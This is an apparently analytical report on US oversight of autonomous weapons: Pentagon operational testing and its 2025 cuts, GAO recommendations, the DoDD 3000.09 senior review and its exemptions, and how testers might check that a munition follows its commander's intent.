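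These powers matter because an autonomous weapon's test results depend heavily on the test conditions. A director who reads the plan beforehand can ask for snow, decoys or jamming. Pointing out after the test that these were missing may be too late, because the troops and the test range may no longer be available.

### A new route without an initial test

In December 2025 Congress made an exception to these rules. Section 218 of that year's defense act (reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*) told the secretary to create an alternative test pathway. Programmes on it do not need a test master plan or an initial operational test.

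Instead of that test, the service must combine developmental and operational testing under a single strategy and continuously collect raw data from tests and from weapons in use. The director has unrestricted access to the data from programmes under the office's oversight, and judges whether each programme is collecting enough and learning from it quickly. But the director can no longer require a particular test or approve the plan in advance.

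Once the department has issued guidance, which was due by mid-June 2026, the secretary can designate any programme for the pathway. The pathway also covers programmes "relating to software and covered hardware" that began after the act became law, so a new drone that depends on its targeting software may well qualify.

The pathway has a sensible basis, since one large test of a program's first version proves little about later versions. But if a service recorded 10,000 flights in good weather and none in snow, the director could report the gap but could not make the service wait until it had tested in snow.

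The same act gave the director a new duty to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* lists this duty first among the office's tasks. The duty need not weaken the office, but officials who think a test is taking too long can now cite it.

### Thirteen recommendations

Critics who think testing is too slow and those who think it is too weak agree that testers often get involved too late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) supports this view. The auditors compared the department's test policies with the practices of leading companies, visited three test organisations and examined documents from eight weapon programmes. Earlier that year, GAO had found that 79 major programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 years for a similar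 group in 2019.

GAO attributes such delays to programmes' unrealistic initial plans. It calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because testers discover that the plans are unrealistic, though programme officials often blame testing for the delays.

GAO looked for four practices: involving testers early, testing repeatedly as the design develops, using detailed digital models of the weapon (digital twins), and asking users for their views throughout. The policies for urgent and software programmes included some of these, but the policies for major and middle-tier programmes, which account for most spending on weapons, largely did not.

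Twelve of the 13 recommendations are the same three, addressed separately to the Pentagon's central test officials, the Air Force, the Army and the Navy. Each of the four should give testers a say in the buying strategy, require repeated testing with digital models, and set up a formal process for getting users' feedback. The last recommendation is that the department's acquisition office write the testers' role into its policies.

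The department agreed with seven recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the recommendation on user feedback and planned only to recommend that managers invite fleet representatives to test meetings. This is especially unfortunate for autonomous weapons, because sailors who use a system every week are well placed to notice when it behaves unexpectedly.

As of March 2026, all 13 recommendations were still open, according to GAO. The department expected to revise its central test policies by the end of 2026. The Army and Navy expected to revise theirs by the end of 2027, and the acquisition office expected to revise its own by January 2028.

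Hegseth ordered a broader change in a November 2025 memo. He told the department to modernise its test facilities and streamline test requirements, which is close to what GAO wanted, but also to reduce test oversight. GAO had already finished its draft and did not assess the memo. Reducing oversight is hard to combine with GAO's approach, because earlier and more frequent testing gives overseers more to follow.

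### The cut of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test director's office to cut its civilian staff and drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. He said an internal review had found that such work made it harder to get the best weapons to troops quickly, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

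Hegseth's argument has some merit. The services already have test agencies, and the director's staff mostly review tests run by others, so removing that layer of review does not by itself cancel any test flights. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026), an audit of the reorganisation, found that the changes had streamlined some of the office's processes.

Opponents reply that a service's test agency reports to a chief who usually wants the weapon. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall said Congress saw the office as an "honest broker". William LaPlante, who once ran Pentagon acquisition, agreed. Their support carries some weight because both men had been on the buying side, where critical test reports are rarely welcome.

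Sources give different figures for the size of the cut. Military Times reported 94 staff beforehand, 82 of them civilians. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* says the new structure had 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, so the whole office shrank by about half. GAO's briefing slides list 126 authorised civilian posts before the cut, 106 of them filled, and also give 30 after it, as Breaking Defense reported.

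An appendix to the audit breaks the civilian posts down by area, with these totals:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

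The figure of 126 includes administrative staff, which probably explains most of its difference from 89. The department's count of 82 civilians may be the number of those 89 posts that were filled, but no source confirms this. Depending on the count, the office lost 63 to 76 percent of its civilian positions or staff. It then regained 15 posts by January 2026, which accounts of the cut tend to omit. Only one of these went to land warfare, which probably includes many of the Army's small drones and loitering munitions.

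The order also ended support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that managed the department's raw test data. For about two months, the action officers, who assess individual programmes, had trouble getting the data they needed. They also lost secure rooms for classified work. The remaining staff had too little expertise in areas such as electronic warfare. That is a serious gap for assessing autonomous weapons, which the military often wants because an enemy may jam the link to the operator.

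The office also lost its senior civilian deputies. Their rank had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes, according to GAO slides quoted by Senator Warren's office. A mid-level official may find it harder to tell an admiral that a test plan is inadequate.

The action officers told GAO that the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They have an interest in saying so, but they also know which test plans they no longer have time to read. GAO agreed that the office had less capacity for oversight, but did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would have caught before the cuts. Such a case would be hard to find so soon.

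The December 2025 defense act requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job, and to fund help from research centres such as the Institute for Defense Analyses. Warren and her co-author argue that GAO's audit shows the department is not meeting this requirement, but because the act does not specify an amount, a secretary who thinks the job is smaller could call a smaller budget sufficient.

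### How many programmes left the list

The list shrank along with the staff. According to GAO, it fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. Breaking Defense reported that 90 programmes came off after Hegseth's order, and gave 173 as the number in May 2025. GAO's figures suggest that 173 was the number left after the removals. GAO's figures show a drop of 92 rather than 90, possibly because the counts were made on different dates.

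The department's list marks each programme for operational testing, live-fire testing or both. POGO counted only the programmes marked for operational testing, which fell by 99, from 251 to 152. The figures of 92 and 99 would both be right if about seven programmes lost their operational oversight but stayed on the list for live-fire testing.

The Army's new rifle, the XM7, is one such programme. It is not autonomous, but it shows that a programme can lose oversight without having performed well. The director's latest annual report had found that the XM7, with its computerised sight, had a low probability of completing a 72-hour wartime mission without a critical failure.

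The office dropped some programmes for reasons other than a lack of staff. Some had ended or merged with others, and the office decided that some no longer needed its oversight. But the timing made Congress suspicious. The new list appeared in late July or early August 2025, around the time of the confirmation hearing for Amy Henninger, the nominee for director. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* reports that she declined to promise that the office would keep accepting congressional requests to oversee particular programmes.

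Even with the shorter list, each civilian post had more programmes to cover. Before the staff cut, there were about four listed programmes for every civilian post in the four warfare areas. With the new list, there were about ten at June 2025 staffing levels and about six after some posts were restored by January 2026. These averages leave out military staff and vacancies, and they count all programmes equally, although a bomber takes far more work than a radio.

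### The middle tier as a way out

By February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 specifically to watch more of them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Action officers feared that the services could use the middle tier and other rapid prototyping routes to avoid operational and live-fire testing.

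Instruction 5000.98 requires an operational demonstration even for unlisted middle-tier programmes, so a service that skipped testing would break the rules. It could more easily run an undemanding demonstration, with a few flights in clear weather and no decoys, and nobody outside the service would have to approve the plan. The action officers described a risk, and GAO does not say that any service has deliberately chosen the middle tier for this reason. Most services choose it for a simpler reason: it is faster.

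GAO suggested considering whether Congress should explicitly require some oversight of middle-tier and classified programmes. The law now guarantees oversight only for the largest programmes and leaves the rest to the director's judgement. A director could legally keep a small autonomous weapon off the oversight list, and having few staff would be a practical reason to do so.

### The reports that disappeared

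Section 139 requires the director to send Congress an annual report by 31 January. The report must assess, among other things, the year's waivers of test requirements and departures from test plans. If it is classified or restricted, the director must also send Congress an unclassified version. For decades the public could read these reports too. A menu on the DOT&E website still listed the 2025 report in May 2026.

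On 30 July 2026 the office removed its links to 25 years of annual reports, according to POGO. Links to the oversight lists also became harder to find. The department called the removal "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". A detailed account of a weapon's weaknesses could help an enemy. But the reports were unclassified and had been public for years, and on 17 August the files were still on the department's website for anyone who knew the addresses. The removal therefore made the reports harder for ordinary readers to find but did little to keep them from a foreign intelligence service.

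On 12 August two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, wrote to Hegseth asking him to restore the reports and reverse the staff cuts. Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes them as the ranking members of two armed services subcommittees. They asked 26 questions, with answers due by 26 August, including how the department would test the programmes dropped from the list, whether defense companies had helped to choose them, and whether more programmes had been removed since.

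The letter relies mainly on section 139 and on what Congress intended. This is a fairly weak legal argument for public access, because the section guarantees an unclassified report only to Congress. POGO makes a better argument by citing a separate law that requires the department to make reports to Congress available to the public, and it concludes that the removal appears to be illegal.

POGO posted copies of the annual reports and oversight lists on its website on 31 August. Readers can use them to check which programmes left the list and what testers had found before then. The copies cannot replace future reports, which matter more for autonomous weapons because most of these programmes are new.

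## The senior review under Directive 3000.09

The officials who carry out the two senior reviews can stop some autonomous weapons from being fielded, a power the operational test director lacks even after reporting that a weapon does not work. If any of these officials refuses to approve a weapon, it should not proceed unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the review for an urgent military need.

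Few weapons reach these officials. The review covers a narrow class of autonomous weapons, and the military service that wants a weapon is the first to judge whether it belongs to that class.

### Which weapons need the review

A programme office can tell whether its weapon needs the review by answering four questions drawn from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023).

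1. Is it a weapon that the directive covers? Besides cyber tools, mines and unarmed vehicles, the directive leaves out unguided munitions and those that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. A first-person-view drone that a pilot steers all the way into a truck may therefore fall outside the directive. If software takes over for the last few seconds, the drone falls inside it.
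2. Is it autonomous? Having one autonomous mode is enough.
3. Does its intended use fall into an exempt category?
4. Does an earlier approval already cover it?

There are four exempt categories:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, as long as they have no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons for local defence against attacks that leave little time to react or that come in overwhelming numbers. They may select only materiel (equipment, not people) as targets. They must protect either an installation with people in it or a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people aboard, though a network may link them to it from elsewhere.
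- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. Some kinds of jamming would qualify.

Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and the normal approvals for buying them. They must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

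The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one for defending crews, perhaps by accident. Unlike the exemption for crews, it does not mention local defence, urgent attacks or attacks in overwhelming numbers. If a supervised missile on a robotic boat destroyed a launcher on shore before the launcher had fired, the Navy could argue that the missile was defending the boat and was therefore exempt. It would struggle to make the same argument for a missile on a crewed destroyer, because the exemption for crews covers only weapons that intercept an attack.

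Under the directive, the department must require a written record whenever a programme decides that its weapon is exempt. The programme should make this record before formal development and again before fielding, whichever buying route it uses. But the directive does not assign anyone outside the service to check the record, so a service that wrongly decides its weapon is exempt might never be told.

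### Three invented weapons

For example, a crew might pick out a particular frigate on radar and fire a homing missile at it from 100 kilometres away. The missile flies to where the frigate should be by then, switches on its seeker and homes in. It is semi-autonomous as long as the crew follows the right procedures, so it needs no senior review. If the maker adds a setting that lets the missile search an area for any ship of the frigate's class, it needs both senior reviews.

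A missile is harder to classify if its software could already search for targets by itself but the Navy plans never to use it that way. The exemption depends on how the military intends a weapon to work, not on everything it can do. Tan describes Anduril's Altius drones as an existing example. They can recognise and track targets and could fly a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still made the final decision to attack. A drone restricted in this way can be exempt.

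A target group can also change while the weapon is in the air. Tan imagines a brigade sending a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not limit how long a selected group stays selected or how far it may spread, so it is unclear whether the drones may look for the tanks one by one. The answer should probably depend on whether the drones can tell those tanks from others of the same model. If they can't, they are searching for a type of tank, which the directive does not accept as a specific target group.

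The base-defence gun guards an airfield against incoming drones. Once a sergeant switches it on, it chooses which drones to shoot and fires without waiting for an order, but the sergeant can stop it. The gun is autonomous, but it is exempt from the senior review because it is supervised, shoots at equipment, intercepts urgent attacks and protects a base with people on it.

The gun would need the senior review if the Air Force moved it to a remote radar station where nobody works, because the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels doesn't cover unstaffed buildings. It would also need the review if it could fire at people climbing the fence, or if drones arrived so fast that the sergeant could not stop the gun before it did unacceptable damage.

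Officers who are unsure whether a gun like this is exempt are now under pressure to decide quickly, because any delay while they find out may be recorded as a risk. In a memo of 5 November 2026, Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The memo sends completed legal reviews to the department's general counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force. It also drops a sentence from an earlier version about a lawyer helping to coordinate "a fielding review", which may or may not have meant the senior review. Vincent does not report any change to the exemptions.

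A loitering munition that circles over a valley and dives at any air-defence launcher of one model is autonomous, because its crew chooses the type of target but the munition selects the individual launcher. No exemption applies, because it attacks instead of defending and uses lethal force. It therefore needs both senior reviews unless an earlier approval covers it, even if the maker creates it by adding a search mode to a semi-autonomous munition that troops have used for years.

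| Question | Homing missile | Base-defence gun | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the directive cover it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it autonomous? | No, the crew selects one frigate | Yes, with an operator supervising | Yes, it looks for any launcher of one model |
| Is its use exempt? | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon | Yes, as local defence of a base with people on it | No |
| Does an earlier approval cover it? | Does not arise | Does not arise | No |
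| Senior review | None | None | Before formal development and before fielding |

### What the officials have to verify

The officials have seven things to verify before formal development and seven before fielding. The two sets only partly match.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
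| Human judgement | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Trials have shown that the weapon, its controls, tactics and training allow it, along with careful and lawful use |
| Limits on an engagement | The design keeps engagements within a time, area and other limits that fit what commanders and operators intend; otherwise the weapon stops or gets new instructions | No separate check |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon take account of them | No separate check |
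| Safety and security | The design reduces the chance and consequences of failures | Safety and security measures are in place, and somebody is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist to test the weapon under realistic conditions | Testers have assessed it under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Training | No separate check | Operators and commanders have, and use, training and doctrine that explain what the weapon can and cannot do |
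| Controls | No separate check | Trained operators can readily understand them, see the weapon's status and switch functions on and off |
| AI principles, if the weapon uses AI | Plans exist to follow them | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

Before formal development, the officials mostly judge designs and plans. The makers of the launcher-hunting munition might show them drawings of its safety devices, a boundary its software will not cross, and a schedule of 230 test flights, but need not show that the munition can find a launcher. Before fielding, the officials should see what happened on those flights, whether soldiers understood the controls, and how long engineers took to correct a fault.

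Even then, the directive sets no minimum reliability, so the officials verify only that testers have assessed it. The amount of testing has to suit the harm that a mistaken strike could cause. This is sensible, since a munition for use in a city needs stronger evidence than one for the open sea, but it leaves three officials to decide whether 230 flights are enough. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy, which would help the officials if the thresholds are ready when a weapon comes up for review.

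The officials consider reliability in both reviews, first through the plans for testing and safety and then through the results. They consider predictability mainly in the second review. Soldiers who understand a munition's limits and can read its controls should predict its behavior better, but neither review requires anyone to measure how often they are right. The earlier limits on time and area help a little, because an operator may know where a munition will stop even without knowing which launcher it will attack.

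The commander's intent appears in two of the checks made before formal development, those on engagement limits and on risks to non-targets, but in none of the seven fielding checks. The fielding check on human judgement comes closest. Other parts of the directive still require tests to give confidence that engagements stay within the limits commanders intend, but an official who followed only the fielding list could approve the munition without seeing any trial evidence about whether it did what its commander wanted.

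### The working group behind the officials

The directive creates an Autonomous Weapon System Working Group to advise the three senior officials, who will not read every test report themselves. The Under Secretary for Policy appoints its chair. The other members represent the under secretaries for engineering and for acquisition, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the operational test director, and four parts of the Joint Staff, including the chairman's lawyers. All members are government employees or serving members of the military.

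The services have no seats of their own in the group, which is probably wise, since they are usually the ones asking for approval. They can consult it early to find out whether a weapon needs the review or what problems might come up in one. For a young company's drone, that informal advice could be more useful than the review itself, because engineers can still change the design cheaply at that stage.

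The group has no vote, and the directive neither requires the officials to follow its advice nor sets a deadline for their decision. The group should still make the review process easier to use. One commentator told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revised directive was "putting in place the mechanics to actually execute these review processes", which suggests that the earlier version lacked them. The group's quality will depend on the offices that supply its members. One member represents the operational test director, whose office Hegseth cut in 2025.

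### When a rapid prototype is due for its first review

The directive ties the timing of the first review to stages that some weapons never go through. For a major programme, the stage is Milestone B, which is hard to miss. For any other programme, it is the preliminary design review, which a middle-tier prototype may never have. A company that builds a bomber drone in three weeks for a Pentagon trial may not have had any government design review.

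On one reading, such a programme should find the nearest equivalent, like the meeting at which engineers settle the design. The directive offers some support for this, because it requires both reviews for a weapon that the department will develop and then field. Programmes are also expected to record their exemptions before formal development "regardless of the acquisition pathway", which makes little sense if some pathways have no formal development.

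On a more literal reading, a weapon that skips the design review never enters formal development, so it needs approval only before fielding. This reading also has some support, because the directive explicitly includes middle-tier programmes and prototypes in its definition of fielding but doesn't mention them in its definition of formal development.

No known published guidance settles the matter. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not, does not, cover S&T", meaning early science and technology work. That clarifies the position of a laboratory, but not of a company whose prototype is nearly ready to sell. The Under Secretary for Policy is responsible for issuing guidance on the directive, and the working group can answer questions from the services, so the department may have an answer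 it has not published.

The nearest-equivalent reading is better because the checks on engagement limits and risks to non-targets come only before formal development. Under the literal reading, the launcher-hunting munition could go straight from a trial to the fielding review without anyone having verified either. The officials would also first see it when the winner of the trial was ready to build thousands. Asking for a different search pattern then would hold up the order, whereas the same request a year earlier might have taken a few weeks of programming.

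### What is known about past reviews

In 2019, more than six years after the directive first took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. This is the clearest public statement about the review's use. The military already had autonomous weapons by then, including the Phalanx, which it had operated for decades, but the directive exempts that kind of ship defence. The statement does not show whether every service had classified its weapons correctly.

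The silence may also reflect caution in the services. Lawfare describes a "widespread misperception" inside and outside the department that the directive bans certain weapons. An officer who believed that would probably drop a proposed autonomous munition, or redesign it as semi-autonomous, before anyone asked for a review. In that case the directive would have affected which weapons the military developed without the officials having to decide on any of them.

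No later official statement is known to have updated the 2019 one. Replicator's weapons might have needed senior review, but in 2023 the Pentagon would not tell Bajak whether it was assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapons. The drones it later named include the Switchblade 600. According to Tan, operators largely piloted earlier versions of it, giving up control only for the final dive at a target they had selected. A munition used that way is semi-autonomous and exempt from the review. If Replicator's other weapons worked similarly, the department could have delivered hundreds without a senior review, but it has not published enough about them for outsiders to check.

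Tan, writing in July 2026, found no reports that the United States had authorised an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no statement from the department that it had not. Tan thinks a natural reading of the directive is that the military does not currently authorise any. That goes a little beyond the text, which sets out how officials can approve such a weapon but does not show whether they have.

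Other evidence shows the Pentagon's interest in fully autonomous weapons more than its approval of them. Tan mentions Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis that could eventually qualify as fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to give up contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The department evidently wanted to keep those options, but the dispute does not show that any particular weapon was under review.

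No approval or refusal is publicly known, but there may have been some. The directive does not require the department to publish its decisions. Members of Congress may know more, because the law requires the department to report waivers to the defense committees within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The department must also report on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons.

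### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2012 version also had two reviews. Most of the later changes add detail to the checks or adjust the exemptions.

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt categories | Three | Four |
| Checks before formal development | Five | Seven |
| Checks before fielding | Six | Seven |
| Who approves | The same three officials both times: the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Two overlapping groups of three, with the Vice Chairman in place of the Chairman |
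| Working group | None in the directive | Advises officials and services |

The new checks make the review harder to pass. In 2012 the Department of Defense required a weapon's design to limit an engagement's duration but not its area. The 2023 version of the directive added checks on area, risks to non-targets, the principles for AI, monitoring of fielded weapons and the ability to reprogram them quickly. A munition that attacked the right kind of launcher within its time limit but in the wrong valley would have met the wording of the old check on engagement limits but would fail the new one.

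The exemptions for defensive weapons became wider. The 2012 version exempted supervised weapons that defended crewed bases, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles from on board. The later version also exempts supervised weapons that defend those craft from elsewhere on a network, and those that defend drones and robotic boats. As the military buys more uncrewed vehicles, more of the weapons that protect them will be exempt.

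The department also dropped a specific rule about jamming. In 2012, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform was exempt from the senior review only if its design kept it from choosing new targets after losing its radio link. The 2023 exemption instead excludes any weapon with an intended autonomous mode. Both versions would send a drone to the review if its maker meant it to choose its own targets when jammed. The 2012 rule also addressed drones that might do so because of a bug, but programmes now have to rely on general requirements about testing and failures to deal with that fault.

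The new version also requires the senior review only for autonomous weapons, while the old one could require it for a semi-autonomous weapon if its use fell outside the permitted categories. Officials used to have to "ensure" that a weapon met the conditions, and now they have to "verify" it. "Verify" fits their job better, since an under secretary can examine evidence but can hardly guarantee how a munition will behave.

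### Criticism of the revision and the officials' defence

Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reviewed the new version soon after it came out and called it an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. They base part of their case on the directive's own definition of failure, which lists causes such as human error, faulty human-machine interaction, jamming and unexpected battlefield situations. In their view, the department has recognised these weaknesses since 2012 without ruling out any of the weapons that have them.

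They also noticed that the department had removed the word "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon. The change matters little, as they acknowledge, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

Officials presented the revision as routine. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023), and said that the Department of Defense had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* gives the same reason and also cites changes in the department and in the world. In the officials' view, the directive's purpose is to identify which weapons need extra scrutiny, never to prohibit them, and the law of war applies to all of them anyway.

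Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive. In his annotated copy of the new text, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), he called it the first major update to the policy since then. This fits Horowitz's description if "major" refers to the amount of rewriting, because the policy is still to review weapons instead of banning them. But Horowitz also called the changes "relatively minor clarifications", which understates the wider exemptions. A programme to arm drone boats with defensive missiles could need the senior review under one version but not the other.

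Neither side can cite a record of review decisions. A list of possible failures does not by itself show that a policy is inadequate, because any honest weapons policy would include one, and testing is meant to establish how serious the failures are. But the officials' defence depends on the extra scrutiny being real, and they have not published a single refusal or a design that a service had to change. Even one example would give critics evidence to assess besides the directive's wording. The critics have a stronger argument when they call for binding rules instead of an internal policy, since the department can rewrite its own directive at any time.

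### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The president's memorandum ordered the department to revise the directive by early September 2026. As of early December, the 2023 text is still the latest publicly known version, although the secretary may have signed a new one without releasing it.

The memorandum hints at what an update might contain. The White House wants the military to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", a phrase that somebody who considers the senior review unnecessary could cite. But it also wants AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. Reliability has its usual meaning. A system is steerable if people can shape its internal behaviour towards a set of objectives, which is fairly close to the question of intent. It is controllable if people can monitor and correct it. Predictability is not on the list. A munition could be controllable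 in this sense if people could monitor it and call it off after it turned towards the wrong vehicle, even if they had no idea beforehand that it would.

The memorandum will also have a classified annex, so some of the rules on military AI may stay secret even if the new directive does not. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, assess that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. The senior review fits that approach, since everyone who takes part works for the department.

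If the Senate committee's draft defense bill became law, the secretary could no longer abolish the review by reissuing the directive. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also make the operational test director's office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so officials reviewing a new version of the launcher-hunting munition could look up what earlier versions had done in the field.

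## Checking that a weapon acts as its commander intended

Nobody can record a near miss without knowing what the commander wanted. But commanders give orders in ordinary language, and testers need something they can measure. The Pentagon's rules address part of this problem by treating intent as a set of limits.

### Intent as limits

A tester can check the directive's limits on time and area with a clock and a map. The Department of Defense does not list target type in this rule, but target type can reasonably count as one of the "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" on an engagement. A weapon that cannot stay within its limits must stop or request further input from its operator.

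The duty to stop or ask gives testers cases with a known right answer. They can put a weapon where it cannot meet one of its limits and see whether it stops. If jamming cuts the radio link, the weapon cannot ask, so it has to stop. The directive does not specify how long a weapon may wait for a reply.

The Department of Defense's definition of an unintended engagement is harder to apply. It covers the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to be targets of US military operations. A munition's failure to attack any enemy launchers is therefore not an unintended engagement, even if its commander sent it to destroy them. The definition also refers to US operations in general. If a munition sent to destroy launchers hits an enemy supply truck on a day when other US units are attacking supply trucks, a programme office could argue that the truck was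 an intended target. Testers can avoid that argument by listing the permitted targets for each mission before the test.

### One order, phrase by phrase

Suppose a commander tells a crew, "Strike the air-defence vehicles in the marked box within 30 minutes, and avoid the hospital." The crew has loitering munitions that choose their own targets, so it must turn the order into settings before launch.

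| Part of the order | Setting | Pass criterion | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Air-defence vehicles" | A list of three launcher models and one radar truck | No attack on anything else in 230 runs | Park buses, cranes and fuel trucks among the launchers |
| "In the marked box" | Four map coordinates, with a 50-metre margin inside each edge | Every impact is inside the box | Put launchers just outside it, jam GPS, and drive one launcher out during the dive |
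| "Within 30 minutes" | No dive may start later than 29 minutes 40 seconds after the order | No impact after 30 minutes | Delay the launch, then reveal a launcher in the last minute |
| "Avoid the hospital" | A no-strike zone reaching 150 metres from the walls | No impact or crash inside the zone | Park a launcher 100 metres from the walls, and cut the engine nearby |
| Duty to stop or ask | Ask the operator if there is a link, otherwise ditch | The munition breaks off whenever it cannot meet a limit and has no new instructions | Repeat the other tests with the link cut |

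Several of these settings depend on details the order does not specify, such as whether the 30 minutes start when the commander speaks or when the munition takes off. Suppose they start when the commander speaks. If the crew needs 5 minutes to enter the settings, the flight takes 12 minutes and the dive takes 20 seconds, the munition has 12 minutes and 40 seconds to search. A crew that started the clock at launch would allow strikes up to 35 minutes after the order, when friendly helicopters might already be over the box.

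The no-strike zone extends 150 metres from the hospital because fragments might fly 100 metres, the munition might miss by 20, and the map might misplace the building by 30. The order to "avoid" the hospital could also forbid flying over it, since the munition might crash there if its engine failed. Banning such flights would leave part of the box unsearched, so the crew should ask the commander whether the order forbids them.

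As in the reliability tests, 230 runs without a strike on the wrong kind of vehicle would show with 90 percent confidence that such strikes happen on at most 1 percent of similar missions. A commander would probably want much stronger evidence about the hospital. Engineers can provide some of it by analysing a simple program that blocks any dive into the zone. The program can be simple because it needs only a position and a map, but no program that simple can confirm that a vehicle is a launcher.

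Testers also need to check how well crews translate orders into settings. They could read an order aloud to tired soldiers, have them enter the settings, and ask an officer who had not heard the order to write down what those settings would make the munition do. If the officer wrote only "strike launchers within 35 minutes", part of the commander's intent would have been lost before launch.

### What the limits leave out

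The order does not include the commander's reason for wanting the vehicles destroyed. If helicopters are about to cross the valley, a launcher with no missiles left hardly matters, but a loaded one parked 100 metres from the hospital is a serious threat. The munition is allowed to attack the empty launcher but must leave the loaded one alone. The commander almost certainly wanted to spare the hospital, but would also want to know about the loaded launcher before sending the helicopters. A munition that skipped that launcher without reporting it would pass every test in the table.

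Programmers could add a rule to attack only loaded launchers. The enemy could respond by covering the tubes, and the munition might then ignore all the launchers.

The situation can also change after launch. Ten minutes into the flight, the commander may cancel the helicopters, or the enemy may set up a field hospital in a school that appears on the map as an ordinary building. The crew can call the munition off if the link is working, and otherwise the time limit at least restricts how out of date the order can become. What the commander believes about the valley is much more likely to stay true for 30 minutes than for six hours, so short missions in small areas require less judgement from the software.

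Tan raises a related problem of responsibility, using the example of drones sent to attack a tank formation that has since scattered. If the drones were allowed to search for individual tanks, their strikes would arguably no longer rest on the judgement an officer made about the formation. If the drones then struck unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

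Testers could examine some of these cases by comparing the munition's choices with those of experienced officers. They might run 100 simulated missions, pause each one just before the dive, and ask five officers whether they would want the strike, given the mission's purpose and the latest news. If the officers were divided on 15 missions, it would be unfair to count those as failures by the munition. The other 85 would show where its choices differed from theirs. This would identify situations in which the crew should keep the final decision, though it would not produce a simple pass mark.

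### What lawyers can settle in advance

The order to avoid the hospital also reflects the law of war, which protects medical facilities. Each service or defence agency must arrange a legal review when it plans to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. For weapons that need senior review, the lawyers coordinate with the Pentagon's general counsel.

The lawyers examine the weapon and its expected use, considering whether a treaty bans it, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at military targets. According to Horowitz, the basic standard is that a weapon fails if nobody could use it in compliance with the law of war. A munition could meet that standard because it can be used lawfully in an empty desert, yet still be unlawful to use in a crowded town. To judge which uses are lawful, the lawyers need the test results, including how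 often the munition mistakes buses for launchers where there are many buses.

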